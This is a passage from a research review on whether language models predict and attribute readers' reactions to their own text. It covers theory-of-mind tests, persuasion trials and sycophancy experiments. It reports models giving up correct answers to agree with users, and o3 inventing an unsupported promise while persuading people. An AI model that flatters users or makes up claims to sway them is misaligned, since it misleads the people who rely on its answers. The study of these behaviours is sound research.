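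Strachan and colleagues also showed that a score can mislead in either direction. In one item from a test of social blunders, Lisa tells a friend that the friend's curtains are horrible, and the question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The correct answer to questions of this type is always no. GPT-4 scored well below people, mostly because it replied that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, it answered every item correctly. LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original test, but follow-up tests suggested that it merely tended to say that characters didn't know things.

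### Newer models and the gap between knowing and using

Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 192 passages built from 12 scenarios, measuring the probability each model gave to the two locations. In 14 of the models, this probability shifted reliably with what the character had seen. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely above guessing, and the best model reached 74.5%, compared to 82.7% for 613 people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but seven further models, most with around 70 billion parameters, did no better than the best of the 41.

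Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's original location when the last sentence said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere than when it said that the character "looks for" it there. They suggest that "thinks" often introduces something doubtful or false, so a model could learn the association from word patterns alone. The size of this effect in people was about average for the models. But what the character had seen affected people's choices more than any model's.

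Trott and colleagues left out the leading companies' closed models, which they say would plausibly do better. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) supports this for questions about what a character knows, but also shows a weakness on other questions. Gu and colleagues wrote two-sentence stories with the help of language models and kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged sound. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't state what Mary can or can't see. The model has to say whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

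Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The results, in per cent correct, include these:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest of the 21 models that Gu and colleagues tested. It scored 64.4% on predicting behaviour, the same as Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024.

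Scores far below 50% mean that a model is making a consistent mistake, most likely judging Mary by what the reader of the story knows. In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its written reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew about or suspected the snake.

When Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less. Claude, at least, could draw the right conclusion when the prompt included the relevant fact, but it often failed to supply that fact itself. Some of the drop on judgement may come from the word "reasonable", since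 buying mouldy crisps is in one sense a bad idea even if Mary doesn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the different types of question more consistently than the models do, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The behaviour question is similar to predicting a reader's reaction, and the same error could make that prediction wrong. Suppose the furniture shop has already sent the customer her refund but she hasn't heard about it. A model that confuses its own knowledge with hers would predict that she is content, and might write her a breezy letter.

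### From watching to taking part

Mary and David never learn what the model says about them. Moore and colleagues review some tasks from developmental psychology that give the test-taker a part to play. In one, a child helps an adult who is struggling to open a box. In others, a child tries to persuade someone by choosing an argument that suits that person's beliefs and preferences. Moore and colleagues think that persuasion tests causal understanding most clearly. Helping tasks are interactive but don't specifically test for it. Explaining why a character in a story bluffed does test for it, but the child is only an onlooker. Moore and colleagues' own persuasion game, MindGames, extends the idea of persuasion tasks to adults and language models.

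Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of language models measure only *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do. They contrast it with *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. They measure the literal kind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly, and the functional kind by *regret*, the points a model gives up by not playing the best possible reply:

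regret per round = average of (points for the best reply − points actually won)

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win earns one point and a loss costs one, so the best reply earns one point every round and random play averages zero. Regret is the average number of points per round by which a player falls short of the best reply, so random play has a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. A simple program that kept a table of past results had a regret of 0.08.

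Some of this gap has nothing to do with understanding other people. Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move, the model's regret was still 0.24, apparently because it had trouble working out that paper beats rock in the middle of a long prompt. A model can also play better than its stated predictions would suggest. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of its partner's moves when asked. It may have predicted better while reasoning about its own move than when asked separately. The accuracy of the forecasts that a researcher elicits is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses forecasts when it acts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the problem as a general "knowing-doing gap".

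A partner who always plays rock is also unaffected by the model's moves. To play well against such a partner, the model needs a forecast, or at least a habit that fits the partner, but no grasp of its own influence. Riemer and colleagues also used partners who play tit for tat, so the model's last move affects the partner's next one. In a coordination game, the DeepSeek-based model did better than the table-keeping program, with a regret of 0.05 against 0.47. But in the prisoner's dilemma, where betraying a tit-for-tat partner provokes a betrayal in return, it gave up 4.8 points a round, compared to 0.2 for the program, even though it predicted 89% of the partner's moves.

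*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports related games played by 251 people and 2,099 players driven by newer models. In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapts to what the employee is likely to expect, chooses whether to inspect. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.55 over 150 rounds and GPT-5 earned 0.53, not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37, but this rose to 0.56 when it was prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. GPT-5 also beat people at a version of rock, paper, scissors, and it was the only kind of player whose score improved as its opponents became more sophisticated. This is a large improvement on the older models Riemer tested, which could not exploit a partner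 who never changed, though the games and opponents differ.

The inspection game comes closer than any false-belief story to testing whether a model considers its own influence. Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical descriptions to each player's choices. One assumes that players repeat choices that were rewarded. Another assumes that they track how often the employer inspects. A third, *influence play*, adds that they anticipate how their own choice will affect what the employer does next. Influence play best fitted the choices of both people and GPT-5, which was given no instruction to make predictions.

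A fitted description summarises a model's choices but does not show how the model arrived at them. The description fitted to GPT-5 was also imperfect. When the researchers used it to generate new games, it changed its move in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5 itself. The instruction to predict the employer's move also seems to have helped for reasons other than good predictions. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned over 50% more with the instruction, even though its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek also improved, though its predictions were no better than chance. Without the instruction, DeepSeek had shirked in nearly every round, so anything that got it to vary its moves might have raised its score.

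Even a perfect fit would not show whether GPT-5 represented the influence as its own, because it always played the employee. A model that knew how this employer responds to any employee could make the same choices without marking any of them as "mine", much as Perry's Z-landers needed no word for Z-land. To test this, researchers could have the model play one game while it reads the record of someone else's, and check whether it adjusts its moves only to the employer who is responding to it. The moves would also need to be written text, since a letter can affect its reader in far more ways than a single choice between fixed options such as work and shirk.

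### Applying a model of minds to oneself

In a standard false-belief item, the model's answer doesn't affect anyone in the story. The answer "garage" is a statement about David, who goes to the garage or the fridge whatever the model answers. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the model attributes readers' reactions to its own text.

The tests could still be relevant because they measure an ability that self-attribution requires. To represent a customer as calming down because of its letter, a model needs some grasp of how words change beliefs and how beliefs change behaviour. If it has that grasp for David, it might be able to put its own letter in the place of Marta's note. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) provides some evidence of this ability. It describes a study in which GPT-4's inferences about the links between what people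 perceive, believe and do followed the human pattern. A model that consistently failed at such inferences would be a poor candidate for self-attribution.

But language models don't reliably apply what they know to new cases. In *SimpleToM*, models often failed to use a fact about Mary when answering the next question about her. It would be optimistic to assume, without testing, that they apply what they know about characters in stories to readers of their own letters.

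Such a test would need a belief that came from a message, and a task in which the right response depends on who wrote the message. Suppose the furniture shop tells the model to correct its own mistakes with the customer but report a clerk's mistakes to the manager. A customer has taken Tuesday off work because a message promised delivery that day, but the van is coming on Thursday. The model has to infer that she will wait at home on the wrong day, trace this to the message, and determine whether it was the writer. The model wrote the message in half the trials, and a clerk wrote a similarly worded one in the rest. A model that predicted customers' beliefs very well but could not identify the writer could only guess whether to contact the customer or the manager.

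The assistant label would reveal which messages the model wrote, so researchers would have to vary it separately, for instance by putting some of the clerk's messages in the assistant's turn and some of the model's in the user's. This test would still cover only messages already sent. For a message the model is about to write, the software could state beforehand whether the customer will receive the model's version or the clerk's. If only the model knows that the date has changed, it should expect the customer to stay at work on Tuesday if she receives its version and to wait at home if she receives the clerk's. Researchers should also ask about each step separately, because a model that sends its correction to the wrong person may have misjudged what the customer believes or failed to recognise its own message.

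## Persuasion experiments with and without a model of the reader

In a persuasion trial, unlike a false-belief story, the model's words reach someone who can respond to them. Besides asking these people for their views before and after the conversation, researchers question a control group, who have no conversation or chat about something unrelated. Chance decides who goes into which group, so the persuasive effect is a simple difference:

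effect = average view afterwards in the persuasion group − average view afterwards in the control group

Random assignment avoids the confounding in the example of letters between friends and strangers, but only the researchers learn the effect, and only after the experiment. A model can have a large effect on readers without having predicted it, just as a printed sales leaflet can persuade people without predicting anything.

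*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers often estimate a message's influence from people's ratings of how effective it seems, and that these ratings may be too high. Someone who gives such a rating is also predicting how readers will react. The trials below instead measured changes in people's views, choices or donations.

### Who made the forecasts in the large trials

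*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after an exchange with a model. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points.

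Hackenburg and colleagues found that information about the person made models only slightly more persuasive. They put the person's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that came with personal details, and gave such details to a separate program that picked the replies. Overall, this added 0.43 points to the effect, and no method added more than one point. If the models persuaded people by working out what would move each of them, the information should have helped more. Perhaps a model already learns most of what it can use from a few turns of conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed 200-word message, and some of that gain could come from answering the person's actual objections, though it could also come from having more room for facts.

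The instructions in the prompt made more difference. A prompt to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared to 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. A prompt for *deep canvassing*, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Prompts that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, and a model can add claims without taking the reader into account.

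*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports somewhat different results. It relates each person's change of view to one feature of the conversation at a time. Questions that helped the model personalise its argument were associated with a small extra shift (0.085 on the study's scale), as were tailored messages (0.082). Calls to action were associated with a much larger shift (0.379), and named sources and numbers with almost none (0.007). But these figures compare conversations that happened to contain a feature with conversations that didn't. If models mostly call for action when the reader is already being persuaded, the comparison will overstate the call's effect.

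Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive in two ways, roughly through habit and through forecasting. For habit, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For forecasting, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's view would move, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the best predicted effect. On open-weight Llama models, imitation added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance, while ranking replies added 2.32. Ranking raised the small Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger version of GPT-4o.

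Llama wrote the candidate replies without seeing their scores. A separate program, the ranker, predicted how the reader would respond to them, as in the furniture shop's software that picks the best of five drafts. The ranker's task was the same whichever model had written the replies. The extra 2.32 points therefore came from reader forecasts that didn't require either program to attribute the reader's reactions to its own text.

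Ranking added only 0.63 points on average to the leading commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may vary less, giving the ranker less to choose from. The models might also already write the kind of reply the ranker prefers, whether from habits learned in training or by predicting readers' reactions themselves.

### Debaters, canvassers and the volume of claims

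Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved people 8.3 points relative to a control group who chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm.

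In the last of their experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared to 6.6 pence for talking with a canvasser. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

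The AI's lead seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the debaters disappeared. (By then the debaters had also practised with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, though this had not clearly improved their results.)

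If the AI had been much better than the debaters at judging what each reader needed to hear, we would expect it to have kept some of its lead at equal length. It could still have had a model of the reader, since matching elite debaters may require one.

The forecasts in this study are harder to attribute. The researchers told the models to provide information, and told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, because earlier trials had found that these approaches worked best. The general prediction that facts would persuade people therefore came from the researchers. Each model still had to choose which facts to give a particular person, and it may have predicted that person's reaction to do so. But a habit of listing the strongest facts on a topic could have produced the same results.

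### A game that depends on what the target knows and wants

Moore and colleagues designed their persuasion game, MindGames, to rule out such habits. Each game has three proposals, for example three policies on AI. A proposal can raise, lower or leave unchanged each of three things, such as the development speed of language models, their safety, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target has its own likes and dislikes and is missing four of the facts. Two of the missing facts would lead it to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one, so the persuader has to disclose only those two.

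In one example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes speed, safety and trust but starts out preferring C. If it learns that A increases speed and C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it switches to B. With one point for each effect the target likes and minus one for each it dislikes, the scores could be:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C |
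|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The two helpful facts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A persuader who discloses facts at random will rarely win. Suppose it makes n disclosures, each drawn from the nine facts, with repeats allowed. It wins if both helpful facts come up and neither harmful one does:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ − 2 × (6/9)ⁿ + (5/9)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The second subtracts the cases in which at least one helpful fact never comes up. Cases in which neither comes up are subtracted twice, so the third term adds them back once. The chance of winning is highest with six disclosures, at 7.5%.

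Moore and colleagues used three kinds of target. In the first experiment, the target was what they call a *rational bot*, a program that always chooses the proposal with the highest score given the information it has. GPT-4o classifies each incoming message by whether the persuader is disclosing a fact or asking what the target knows or likes, and the bot gives a scripted reply. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers no information, and rhetoric has no effect on it. In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers assigned. In the third, people acted on their own values, which they had reported in a survey.

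In the *revealed* condition, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the *hidden* condition, it had to find out. The persuaders were either people or o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. They won the following shares of their games:

| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
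| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did much better than people when it was shown the target's mental states, and no better than chance when it wasn't. Its 65% success rate in the revealed condition is some of the best evidence that a model can choose a message by its effect on a reader. To win, o3 had to find two facts that would change the target's choice without disclosing facts that would lead it to a different proposal. Moore and colleagues note that a simple heuristic could be enough, such as matching the target's preferences to the available facts. That heuristic would still have to predict which proposal the target will choose.

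In the hidden condition, o3 disclosed too much before learning enough about the target. People asked the bot an average of 6.1 questions about what it knew or liked and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one transcript, o3 opened by saying that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust, but didn't ask how the target felt about speed and trust until its fourth message. The target disliked both, and o3 couldn't take back what it had disclosed.

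### What o3's failure could mean

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind. In their view, the model relies on associative theory of mind, while people also use causal theory of mind.

They also acknowledge other explanations. o3 might have trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what it has yet to find out. The bot is also unusually uncooperative, which could handicap a model that learned from ordinary conversation, where people volunteer relevant information. GPT-4o may have misread some messages, although its labels for disclosures agreed with a human rater's on 89% of a sample of 74.

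The high score in the revealed condition suggests that o3's main difficulty was getting the information rather than using it. That might reflect a habit more than a lack of understanding. Moore and colleagues suggest that training may have taught o3 to associate long, informative answers with reward. A model with that habit could represent that people have different preferences and still give a long answer before asking what those preferences are.

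*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar pattern with o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. The model won 78% of revealed games against the bot but did not reliably beat chance in hidden ones. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and valued, while no model did so in more than 23%. The two studies share the same 124 human players, so the later one confirms the result only for models.

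The version of o3 in these experiments dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did in the inspection game.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

With people as targets, o3 won 51% of the hidden games in the second experiment while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human targets sometimes volunteered what they cared about, for example by asking which proposal was best for the environment, so o3 may not have needed to ask.

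But cooperative targets are only part of the explanation. Moore and colleagues worked out what the rational bot would have chosen after receiving the facts disclosed in each conversation. In the hidden condition, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won only 2% of these games. Across the experiment, targets made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20% and a better one in 19%, so the people who gave in were not making poor choices. When two proposals score the same, the bot keeps its original preference, whereas a person may go along with the persuader.

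In the third experiment, persuaders could also change what people valued. o3 sometimes added details that the game had not provided. In a conversation about ocean energy, it assured the target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, although the game specified only how each proposal would affect energy production, marine life and the coastal economy. The bot would have ignored this promise, but it might reassure a person, and o3 could make such a promise without knowing anything about that person.

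Moore and colleagues attribute much of o3's success with people to how much information it gave them, which would fit the results of the political trials. Their supplementary analysis offers less support for this explanation. In the second experiment, longer messages were associated with less success, and o3 still outperformed human persuaders after the researchers adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed, so it remains unclear what made o3 persuasive to these people.

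The results with human targets also come from a minority of the games, 184 of 413 in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. Moore and colleagues excluded games that broke off early and games in which the target's first choice, before any messages, did not fit their assigned or reported values. The 94% in the table is 17 wins out of 18. When they put back the games with a poorly fitting first choice, o3 no longer did reliably better in the third experiment when it could see the target's mind than when it could not. Its lead over human persuaders in the revealed condition remained in both experiments.

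Winning every hidden game would not show that a persuader attributes the bot's change of mind to itself, because the bot's choice depends on which facts it has received, not on who supplied them. Researchers could make authorship matter by adding a helper to the conversation and having the bot accept facts only from the persuader, who knows this rule. Suppose that, in the example above, the helper has disclosed that C reduces safety and the persuader has disclosed that A increases speed. The bot counts only the fact about A, which leaves A and C tied at one point each, so it stays with C. A persuader that knows which message was its own should now repeat the fact about C, whereas one that treats both messages as its own will expect the bot to choose A. As in the test with the delivery dates, the researchers would also need to vary the labels on the messages.

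### Forecasting the effects of other people's messages

Other researchers have tested forecasting separately from persuasion. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In a survey experiment, researchers show each person a randomly chosen version of a text or question, then compare the answers of people who saw different versions. Hewitt and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to simulate how a range of Americans would answer after seeing each version. The difference between the simulated groups' answers was its prediction of the effect.

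Across 476 effects, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies, so GPT-4 was not simply recalling results from its training data. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

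People were randomly assigned to see different versions, so GPT-4's predictions count as interventional forecasts. But GPT-4 could make them without comparing the versions, because it only had to simulate the reaction to one version at a time. The researchers then calculated the difference.

Predictions can also have large errors despite a high correlation. If three messages moved people by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicted 3, 6 and 9, the correlation would be a perfect 1. These predictions would be good enough for choosing the most persuasive message but not for deciding whether any was worth sending. Predicting a population's average reaction is also different from predicting one reader's. A persuader may have to choose between 12 similar replies to the same person, and their effects could differ much less than those of the versions in a survey experiment.

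Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, later extend such forecasts to field experiments, which measure what people do in real settings rather than their survey answers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, however, warns that simulated respondents sometimes approximate human behaviour but are an unreliable replacement for people.

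### When the same model can persuade and forecast

In the persuasion trials, researchers measured the effects of the models' own words but did not ask the models to predict them. In the forecasting studies, models predicted the effects of messages that researchers had written. Together, these results do not establish that a model with both abilities knows what its own words will do.

In some conditions of the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the candidate replies, and a version of GPT-4o trained to predict changes of view chose between them. The writer and the ranker started out as the same network, but the ranker's task was the same as when Llama wrote the candidates. It had to predict how the reader would respond to a reply, and it could do so without recognizing that a related model had written the reply.

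The two abilities could be just as separate inside a single model. To look for a connection, researchers could have a model write 12 replies, remove every sign of which one it was most likely to send, and ask it to predict the effect of each. If it predicted the greatest effect for its most likely reply much more often than one time in 12, its writing would at least agree with its predictions. But training could also produce this agreement by instilling persuasive habits.

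Even if researchers showed that a model's forecasts of readers' reactions guide its writing, as they may have guided o3's in the revealed games, the model might not attribute those reactions to its own text. It could predict how a reader will respond to a message without representing who wrote it, just as a coach can predict an opponent's response to a move regardless of whether the coach or the player makes it.

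## Sycophancy and whether agreement depends on who will read the answer

The persuasion trials measured how a model's words change a reader's view, and sycophancy is influence in the opposite direction. People often describe sycophancy as an attempt to please. If they are right, it is a good place to look for self-attribution, because a model that agrees in order to please someone has to connect its own answer with that person's reaction.

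In the earlier example, a customer insists that her oak table is cheap pine. The model has access to the order record and would otherwise answer "oak", but after her remark it answers "pine". *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) calls this *factual sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a claim because the user appears to support it, even though it would otherwise recognise the claim as false.

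### Four explanations of the same answer

If raters preferred agreeable answers during training, the model could have learned to agree with whatever a user asserts, without predicting how anyone will react.

The model may instead be treating the customer's remark as evidence, since she has the table in front of her and order records can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues use the term *in-context updating* for revising an answer in light of information in the prompt. Users usually want this, for instance when they supply a fact the model lacks. On this explanation, the model's mistake is to give an unsupported remark too much weight.

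Another possibility is that the model makes a reader forecast. It predicts that the customer would rather hear "pine", and this prediction makes it more likely to give that answer.

Or the model may choose "pine" to get her approval. It would then represent the answer as something it is about to say, and her approval as the result. Only this explanation involves the model attributing an effect to its own answer.

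Researchers can test these explanations by changing who makes the claim and who will read the answer. In the example, they predict the following:

| Why the model answers "pine" | A carpenter calls the table pine, instead of the customer | The customer will never see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of agreeing with users | Less agreement, if the habit covers only the user's own views | No change |
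| Treating the claim as evidence | More agreement, if the carpenter seems more reliable | No change |
| Forecast of her approval | Less agreement, unless she seems to share his view | Less agreement, if the model predicts what will actually happen |
| Its own means to her approval | Less agreement, unless she seems to share his view | Less agreement |

The entry for the forecast has a condition because a model can predict how someone would react to text they will never read. It might estimate how the customer would take the word "pine", and lean towards that word, without checking whether she will read the answer. Its agreement would then stay the same when she can't see the answer. More than one explanation can also apply to the same answer.

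### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly and added to each a sentence supporting a wrong answer. To make that answer tempting, they chose the wrong option that another model had scored highest.

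The sentence then attributed the wrong answer to different sources: the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or several experts who agreed. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. Every type of source swayed the models, and credible ones did so much more often than the user did. The models were also more likely to adopt an answer when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for its source (20%, 50% or 90%). A user who merely reported the tool's result swayed most models nearly as much as the tool itself did.

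In a further test, the user backed one wrong answer and another source backed a different one. When the models changed their answers, they more often adopted the answer backed by the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

We would expect this pattern if the models treated claims as evidence. A tendency to agree with users out of habit, or to seek their approval, would not by itself make a textbook more influential than the user. But the user's unsupported belief did move the models more than a friend's did. Perhaps the models treated someone working on a question as slightly better informed than a friend who happened to comment on it. Habitual agreement with users or approval-seeking would also explain the difference.

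*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's stated opinion changed the models' answers, but the user's stated level of expertise made a negligible difference. This result fits the evidence explanation less well, because models that weighed a user's opinion as evidence should have given an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's. Newer models may be better at taking expertise into account, or models may weigh credentials only when they belong to someone other than the user.

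Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models accepted suggestions from users and from trustworthy sources. They added questions that the model had initially got wrong, and on those the user or source suggested the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these rates include agreement with both true and false claims. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected most suggestions from trustworthy sources, including some that would have corrected its mistakes.

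A low rate of agreement is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose counting a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives some cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example by dropping a needed correction. By this rule, accepting a user's correct suggestion for good reason is not sycophantic.

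### Changing who reads the answer

The user in these experiments both makes claims and reads the answer. To separate the two roles, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false belief moved answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions.

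A model that ignored the instructions would give the same result, so Shapira and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They asked the models who would receive the answer and whether the user could respond to it, and they had the models choose between two words, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, SAFE always earned 0.4 points, while RELAY earned 0.8 if the user received the response and nothing if only the grader did. In other versions, SAFE always earned more, to catch a model that chose RELAY whenever the user would see the response. They report that the models correctly identified the audience and used this information when it was relevant.

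To choose correctly between RELAY and SAFE, a model must use a fact about what will happen to its own response, which is one part of self-attribution. But the prompt states exactly how many points follow from delivery, so the model does not need to predict anything about the user's mind.

The audience result is evidence that these models don't agree with false claims to win approval from the person who will read the answer. That evidence is limited because the models were told that only correctness counted, which gave them less reason to seek approval even when the user could see the answer. If seeking approval normally increases agreement, the instruction might have removed that increase from both conditions, leaving only the agreement that comes from habit or from weighing evidence. A version without the instruction would be a better test of ordinary conversation.

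The models also had to reply with a single option letter, so they could not do what a person might do to please a mistaken friend without lying, such as praise the question or mention the error only in passing.

Training also complicates the picture, because a person or another system usually evaluates the model's answers during post-training. A model could therefore learn to write for approval without learning to check whether anyone will read the answer, because checking would almost never have made a difference. Its behavior would look the same as that of a model that predicts a reader's reaction but ignores whether the answer will reach a reader.

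Even if agreement had fallen when the user couldn't see the answer, we wouldn't know whether the models represented the answer as their own means to approval or only registered that the user would be reading something. Researchers could separate these by telling the model that the customer will read the clerk's answer tonight, while the model's own answer goes into a file. A model that only registers that she will be reading should still lean towards "pine", but one that tracks which answer is its own should not, because its answer can't please her if she doesn't read it.

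*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed claims that they should have corrected. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. At least part of the increase therefore seems to come from a personal tone in the prompt, rather than from models using the profile to predict what that user wants to hear.

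### What changes inside the network

Shapira and colleagues next looked for the parts of a network that support factual sycophancy. They needed access to the models' *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so they used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight *w*, they estimated what would happen to the *loss* on a sycophantic answer if they set that weight to zero. The loss is high when the model gives the answer a low probability:

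estimated change in loss = −w × (rate at which the loss changes with w)

They averaged this over 512 examples of sycophancy. A large positive average meant that removing the weight should make sycophantic answers less likely. They protected the weights that seemed most important for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the model's other weights to zero, out of billions in total.

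The original Llama model changed its answer in 57.4% of cases when the user suggested a wrong option or expressed doubt, compared with 37.5% for the pruned model. Removing 1,000 other weights of similar size from the same parts of the network left the rate at 57.4%. The pruned models performed about as well as before on most general tests.

Pruning also made both models less responsive to professors, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had chosen the weights using only examples with users. The models became less likely to accept both false claims and helpful corrections. When the researchers chose weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70–85%, so responding to users and responding to reliable sources share some mechanisms but probably not all.

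One test is hard to explain if models agree only because they treat users' claims as evidence. The user expressed a wish about the answer instead of a belief, for example "I'd be pleased if you said [option]". A wish is not evidence about the answer to a science question, yet the original Llama model gave in 57.7% of the time, about as often as it did to beliefs and doubts. Qwen gave in 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for beliefs and doubts.

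These models may have been responding to the prospect of approval, which the prompt mentions explicitly. They may also have treated the wish as a request, since another version of the prompt reads "Please let it be" followed by an option, and post-training teaches models to follow requests. An audience test could help distinguish these explanations, because a model responding to the prospect of approval should stop choosing the option the user wished for when she can't see the answer, while a model that follows any request might not. Shapira and colleagues ran their audience test with stated beliefs and on different models, so it doesn't settle what happens with wishes.

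### How an opinion reaches the answer

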